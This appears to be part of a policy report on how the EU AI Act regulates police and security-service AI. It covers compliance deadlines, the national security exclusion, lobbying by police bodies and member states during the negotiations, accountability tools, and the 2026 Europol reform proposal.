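The compliance date depends on when the first unit of a given type and model went on the market or into service. If the company supplies its burglary tool to one force in November 2027, it can sell identical copies to other forces in 2029, and none of them has to comply until August 2030. This gives providers a reason to release systems just before the deadline and then avoid improving them.

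Article 111(1), reproduced on the reference page *EU AI Act*, sets a separate deadline for AI components of the EU's large databases. Components in service before 2 August 2027 must comply by 31 December 2030. The 2031 date in some accounts probably comes from counting from the following day. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex X* lists these databases, which include the Schengen Information System, which holds alerts on wanted people and objects, and ETIAS, the travel screening system. A national force's own software does not get the later deadline just because it searches one of these databases.

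Because the AI Omnibus left Article 111(1) unchanged, a component that eu-LISA adds in October 2027 would be too late to qualify for the December 2030 deadline. It would still be early enough to fall under Article 111(2), so it would apparently have to comply by August 2030. A component added in 2028 would have to comply from the start.

### What counts as national security

The exclusion in Article 2(3) depends on whether a system's purpose is "exclusively" military, defence or national security, not on the type of body using it, so it does not automatically cover an intelligence service. Where the exclusion applies, the system is exempt from the whole Act, including the bans. The Act would therefore not prevent a security service from using live facial recognition at a demonstration for a genuine national security purpose, although national law and the European Convention on Human Rights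 still might.

A security service might use a program to map the contacts of suspected foreign spies. If it passes the program to a drug squad, even temporarily, the exclusion does not cover the squad's use. Recital 24 of the Act makes the new user responsible for ensuring that the system complies. The service may keep using its own copy outside the Act. If the developer intended the program for both bodies from the start, the European Commission would require it to meet the high-risk rules, provided the Act lists the police use as high-risk. The same applies to a tool that police and intelligence services build together. The intelligence service would still have no duties as a deployer.

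The law is less clear if the service keeps the program and passes on only a name. If it ran the search because the drug squad asked, there is a good argument that it was doing law enforcement work. If it came across the name while looking for spies and volunteered it, the exclusion probably still applies, and police could then act on the output of a system that no AI Act authority has examined.

EU case law limits how broadly governments can define national security. In *Privacy International* (2020), the Court of Justice considered a British law that required telecoms companies to give security agencies bulk communications data. It held that a national security purpose does not by itself make EU law inapplicable. In *La Quadrature du Net*, decided the same day, the Court described national security as protecting the essential functions of the state and the fundamental interests of society,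 and distinguished this from fighting crime in general, even serious crime. In 2022, in an Irish case arising from a murder conviction, it refused to treat particularly serious crime as equivalent to a threat to national security.

A 2024 case, *Österreichische Datenschutzbehörde*, concerned an Austrian parliamentary inquiry into a state protection agency. The Court held that data protection law could apply to the inquiry even though the agency was responsible for national security. The ruling supports judging an activity by its purpose rather than by who or what it involves.

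These judgments concern privacy law, and not all of them help someone challenging a security service's AI. In *La Quadrature du Net*, the Court accepted that the EU's electronic privacy directive does not apply when a state intercepts communications itself without imposing duties on companies. A security service running its own software looks more like that case. The judgments are more useful for deciding whether a purpose is really national security. Article 2(3) also requires that the purpose be exclusively national security. Terrorism is both a crime and a threat to national security, so a counter-terrorism unit could plausibly invoke the exclusion. But if the unit also uses the system to build a case for prosecution, its use is no longer exclusively for national security.

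### The argument over the exemptions

European Digital Rights (EDRi), a network of digital rights groups, argued in 2024 that the Act set separate, weaker rules for police, migration and security authorities. It also feared that governments would invoke national security to avoid the Act altogether. Statewatch has criticised the secrecy around police and border systems, and the long transition period for the EU's databases. Both objections are about accountability, because people cannot easily challenge a system if they do not know that the police use it.

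The case for secrecy is strongest for operational details. A burglar who knew which data a police tool relied on could avoid leaving it, and publishing a search could reveal an informant or warn a suspect. But these risks do not explain why the public is not allowed to know that a force has such a tool, or why even the non-public database omits the summary of the impact assessment. The Act could have required forces to publish a system's name and general purpose, with exceptions where that would endanger an investigation.

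Governments also have a constitutional argument. Article 4(2) of the Treaty on European Union makes national security the "sole responsibility" of each member state, so EU legislators had little room to regulate intelligence services through the AI Act. This is a good reason for some version of Article 2(3), but not for the police exemptions, which lighten the duties on police. The EU already regulates how police handle personal data, and the AI Act itself regulates their AI. The police exemptions were a political choice, and the Treaty would not prevent legislators from narrowing them.

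## What the agencies and police said during the negotiations, and how they prepared

The European Commission proposed the AI Act on 21 April 2021. The Council of national governments agreed its position unanimously on 6 December 2022, and the European Parliament adopted its own on 14 June 2023. The two sides reached a deal in December 2023, after more than 30 hours of talks. Police use of AI was among the last issues they settled.

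In October 2023, the Presidency of the Council of the EU gave the member states' ambassadors a comparison of the two positions. The last column shows the outcome.

| Issue | Council | Parliament | Adopted Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live identification in public | Ban, with wider exceptions than the Commission proposed | Ban without exceptions | Ban with three exceptions |
| Retrospective identification | High-risk | Only with a judge's authorisation, for listed offences | High-risk; authorisation needed except to identify a suspect initially |
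| Emotion recognition by police | High-risk | Banned | High-risk |
| Predicting a person's crimes | High-risk | Banned | Banned if based solely on profiling or personality traits |
| Police systems in the EU database | Exempt | Public entries | Non-public entries |
| National security | Excluded | No exclusion | Excluded if it is the exclusive purpose |

The Council did better on most of these issues. Parliament's plan for recorded footage also had a practical flaw, because it tied searches to a treaty list of cross-border crimes that includes corruption but not murder. Parliament wanted AI components of the EU's large databases to comply within four years of the Act's entry into force, which would have meant August 2028. The Act gives the older components until the end of 2030.

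But the Council had asked for more than it got. *The Member States' Wish List*, by the journalist Henning, includes the text the Council tabled in the December talks. That text allowed live searches for suspects in nineteen categories of crime. The Act dropped three of them: computer crime, arson and trafficking in cultural goods. The Council wanted 48 hours to request authorisation in urgent cases and got 24. It also wanted police to be able to start an urgent search before completing the impact assessment.

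The difference on predictive policing was larger. The Council would have banned police from investigating someone solely because of a prediction, but only if they had no reasonable suspicion and made no "meaningful human assessment". An officer could have exempted a list of likely burglars from that ban by carefully reviewing each name, but under the adopted Act such a review would not exempt the list.

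In a few places, the Act is looser than the Council's December text, which required a judicial authority to approve live searches and had no general exception for missing persons. The Council also wanted to let police sort people by traits such as race or religion if these were directly linked to a crime. The Act contains an exception for categorising biometric data in law enforcement, although first reports suggested that Parliament had defeated the Council's proposal. Officials had to draft much of the detail after the political deal, so early accounts of who had won are unreliable on such points.

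Parliament's negotiators were also divided. Digital Watch's *Leading MEPs push back on EU AI rulebook’s law enforcement section* reports that the two lead negotiators, Brando Benifei and Dragoș Tudorache, circulated a counter-proposal that allowed targeted searches for victims and suspects of listed crimes. In the December talks, Tudorache reportedly supported the Council's demands for a time, while Benifei opposed them. Iratxe García Pérez, the leader of Parliament's Social Democrats, also reportedly supported the demands. Henning points out that her party governed Spain, which was chairing the Council and wanted to present a successful compromise.

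### Who asked for the exceptions

In May 2022, seven months before the Council agreed its position, the European Police Chiefs Convention issued a public statement calling for specific exemptions for police. Statewatch's *Automating Authority* describes the statement as the public part of a broader, otherwise secret effort to weaken the Act's protections.

Much of the less visible work took place in the Clearing Board's Strategic Group on AI, which France and the Netherlands co-led as of 2023. Documents released to Statewatch show that the group met at least 19 times between the Commission's proposal and the Act's adoption, and that the Act was on the agenda of all but one meeting. In March 2022, the group was writing a two-page statement of the police position. At the time, the Council's telecoms working party, which was negotiating the Act, was about to discuss the articles on law enforcement.

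A year later, the group turned to Parliament's amendments. According to its March 2023 agenda, members were to focus on the proposed bans, including those on live identification, individual risk assessments and untargeted scraping of facial images. In June, the group discussed how Parliament's compromise amendments would affect its position paper.

Europol lobbied the Commission directly. According to Computer Weekly, Europol officials wanted police forces across Europe to use AI in their investigations without new limits from the coming Act. At a 2022 meeting with a senior home affairs official, Europol also argued that it needed good data to train algorithms.

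eu-LISA gathered the views of national authorities. In its 2021 survey, they rated AI under human supervision and biometric recognition in investigations as "more feasible", and unsupervised live biometric recognition as "less feasible". The authorities may have been thinking of technical or legal obstacles, so the answers do not show that they opposed live recognition. They do suggest that it was not the first thing most of them expected to use.

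FRA had different concerns, including discrimination in policing. Statewatch quotes FRA's summary of how people of different ethnic backgrounds experience policing in Europe: "Racist comments, more frequent stops and even violence". In 2022, FRA published a simulation of how feedback loops in predictive policing can reinforce such patterns.

These positions did not amount to a common position of the Hub. The Strategic Group belonged to the Clearing Board, which represents national police, and Europol was speaking for itself. FRA, which also took part in the Hub, was worried about how police would use the freedom Europol was asking for.

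### Did the police change the Council's position?

A Hub document credits the Strategic Group with having "triggered important changes in the Council position on the AI Act". The changes it lists concern the definition of AI, the classification of systems, remote biometrics, fingerprinting and exceptions for law enforcement. The exceptions include relief from having to publish the AI systems that police use or develop.

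Several of these changes did happen. The Council widened the exceptions for live identification and exempted police from the public database. It also proposed to remove "crime analytics", software that searches large datasets for hidden links between people, from the high-risk list. But Statewatch could not verify from the documents it obtained that the group had caused any of this. The group's agendas do not show whose wording ended up in a Council draft.

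The claim is weaker for some items than for others. Parliament wanted to treat nearly all biometric identification as high-risk, even when a person knowingly gives fingerprints. The Commission's original proposal had already limited the category to *remote* identification, so the police were partly defending an existing limit. The definition of AI affected every industry the Act covers, so the police can hardly have been the only ones with an interest in it.

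National governments also pushed for the same exceptions. For Investigate Europe's *France spearheads member state campaign to dilute European AI regulation*, journalists analysed more than 100 documents from meetings of the member states' ambassadors and spoke to people who attended the negotiations. They concluded that France had engineered amendments, including some that gave police and border officials more freedom to use AI in public spaces.

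France also co-led the Strategic Group, so the two campaigns are hard to separate. French police may have persuaded their government, or the government may have used the group to win support for a position it already held. The group probably had some influence, because it was preparing a paper just as the working party reached the police articles. "Triggered" is a stronger claim, made by the Hub, whose secretariat had good reason to advertise results while it was asking for staff and money.

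The lobbying continued after the Act was agreed. By September 2024, the Strategic Group was monitoring the Commission's guidelines and the work of the AI Board, where member states coordinate how they apply the Act. In January 2026, Ireland led a letter, backed by 23 member states, asking that the guidelines not undermine law enforcement capabilities (Bertuzzi, 2026, *EU countries press for law enforcement considerations in AI law guidelines*). The draft guidelines published that May left several police tools off the high-risk list, but the timing alone does not show that the letter caused this.

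### Preparing for the Act

The Hub's AI cluster held a short kick-off meeting in March 2024 and its first full meeting in April, two months before the Act's formal adoption. National members described how their governments were implementing the law, and Europol, CEPOL and the Joint Research Centre presented AI tools. The cluster met again in June and September, and compliance with the Act was still one of its main subjects in 2025.

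Several presentations at the April meeting dealt with bias. Statewatch objects to this focus, drawing on the academics Agathe Balayn and Seda Gürses, who argue that "debiasing" turns a social problem into a design problem. If officers stop one ethnic group more often than others, developers can adjust a model until its errors fall equally on every group, but the officers will go on making the same stops. This is a good argument against relying on debiasing alone, but it doesn't justify leaving a biased model uncorrected. In its 2024 report on AI and policing, Europol treated bias as a problem that police have to address.

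The Hub has been working on accountability since 2021 through the Accountability Principles for Artificial Intelligence (AP4AI) project. Europol's Innovation Lab runs the project with CENTRIC, a security research centre at Sheffield Hallam University in England. Eurojust, CEPOL and the EU's asylum agency have supported it, and FRA has advised on it. The project produced twelve principles, including legality, explainability, and "enforceability and redress".

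The principles are too general for an officer to judge from them whether a particular program is lawful. The project has a compliance checker, CC4AI, for that purpose. It is an online questionnaire that police forces can use to examine whether a technology or technique complies with the Act and the principles. The principles are public, but only law enforcement authorities can use the checker.

Statewatch calls this "a form of self-regulation". It acknowledges that data protection authorities will supervise police AI from outside, but considers them badly short of money and staff. It fears that police will point to the principles and the checker as proof that they need no further scrutiny.

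The agencies present the tools as a way to help police comply, and this is partly right. The Act already makes most providers of police systems assess their own products, and a questionnaire helps a small force without specialist lawyers do this. A good result on the questionnaire has no special status under the Act, so a market surveillance authority can still inspect the system and disagree. The EDPS's *Executive summary of the Europol inspection report* (2026) describes an outside inspection that examined whether Europol's use of facial recognition was strictly necessary and proportionate, and whether the agency had controls against false matches and bias. That inspection applied Europol's data protection rules, however, and national forces answer to other authorities.

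The restricted access is harder to defend. The Hub could publish the blank questionnaire, which contains no information about any investigation, and keep completed ones confidential because they might reveal how police work. If a question misstates the law, every force that relies on it could make the same mistake, and outsiders who might have noticed the error cannot see the question.

In February 2026, when the Hub's 2025 activity report and 2026 work plan were before COSI, the Council of the EU also circulated papers on the Hub's "state of play and way forward" and on the future of Europol. Europol's future may matter more for the Hub.

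### The proposed Europol regulation

The European Police Chiefs (2025) called for further efforts to help Europol keep pace with cross-border crime. The European Commission proposed a new Europol regulation the following year, on 24 June 2026. *Upgrading Europol* (2026), written before the proposal, predicted that the reform would go beyond new tools and move European policing towards shared infrastructure and intelligence.

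Under the proposal, Europol would develop AI on a larger scale. Article 59 would let three countries that wanted software to sort through seized video ask Europol to build it, instead of forming a Core Group and developing it themselves. Europol would first check whether an equivalent already existed and whether buying from a supplier outside the EU would create security risks. If it found development necessary and feasible, it would have to build and host the software.

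Article 61 would let Europol train and test the system in an isolated environment, which private companies taking part in the research could also use under safeguards. For high-risk systems, the environment would have to meet the applicable requirements for AI Act "sandboxes", in which developers test systems under an authority's supervision. If the software carried Europol's name, Europol would be accountable to the EDPS for it, and the three countries would remain responsible for their own compliance.

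The European Commission estimates that the whole reform would cost the EU about €1.05 billion in additional resources. Its impact assessment did not cover technology development, on the grounds that this already had broad support. That is a weak reason, because support from the people consulted is little evidence of how the systems will affect those whose data they process. The Commission had begun its consultations with COSI, Europol's management board and national police chiefs.

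The proposal's chapter on innovation does not mention the Hub. It would create an Innovation Advisory Group in which member states and agencies share their plans and coordinate their projects, which is close to what COSI asked the Hub to do in 2020. Frontex, eu-LISA and Eurojust could each appoint a representative. FRA could attend only if Europol invited it, although other parts of the proposal provide for cooperation with FRA and for a Fundamental Rights Officer inside Europol. The Hub could continue alongside the group, since Article 66 would let Europol take part in cooperation networks with other agencies. But if coordination moved from the Hub to the group, FRA would lose the guaranteed place that COSI gave it.

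In August, the EDPS objected mainly to the proposal's data rules, which would let Europol process data about people with no established link to a criminal investigation, for an extended and unspecified period, according to Eunews' *Europol* (2026). Eunews quoted the Supervisor, Wojciech Wiewiórowski, as saying, "We cannot sacrifice fundamental rights in pursuit of security." The objection is relevant to AI because Europol could process personal data for research and innovation, among other purposes.

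The Commission replies in the proposal that police now seize huge, unsorted datasets, and that Europol often cannot tell who is relevant until it has analysed them. Europol would have to store separately any data about people outside the usual categories, and delete it once it had served its purpose. The Commission's reply explains why Europol needs to look at such data, but not why the law should set no clear time limit on the analysis.

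EDRi's *Proposed Europol reform dangerously erodes privacy, automates surveillance, and sidelines oversight* adds that Europol could start sensitive processing without the EDPS's prior approval if Europol itself judged the matter urgent, or if the EDPS gave no opinion within two months. The Commission describes the urgent route as exceptional, and Europol would have to notify the EDPS beforehand and consult it afterwards.

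Before the proposal appeared, Statewatch had raised a related concern about Europol's plan to divide its testing environment in two, with one part for testing algorithms on "a live, operational dataset containing personal data". Statewatch added that keeping personal data out of the tests would not be enough, because a tool developed without it can still lead to someone's arrest. The European Parliament's *New Europol Regulation* notes that Parliament will decide on the proposal on an equal footing with the Council, so the two institutions that negotiated over police AI in 2023 will have to do so again.
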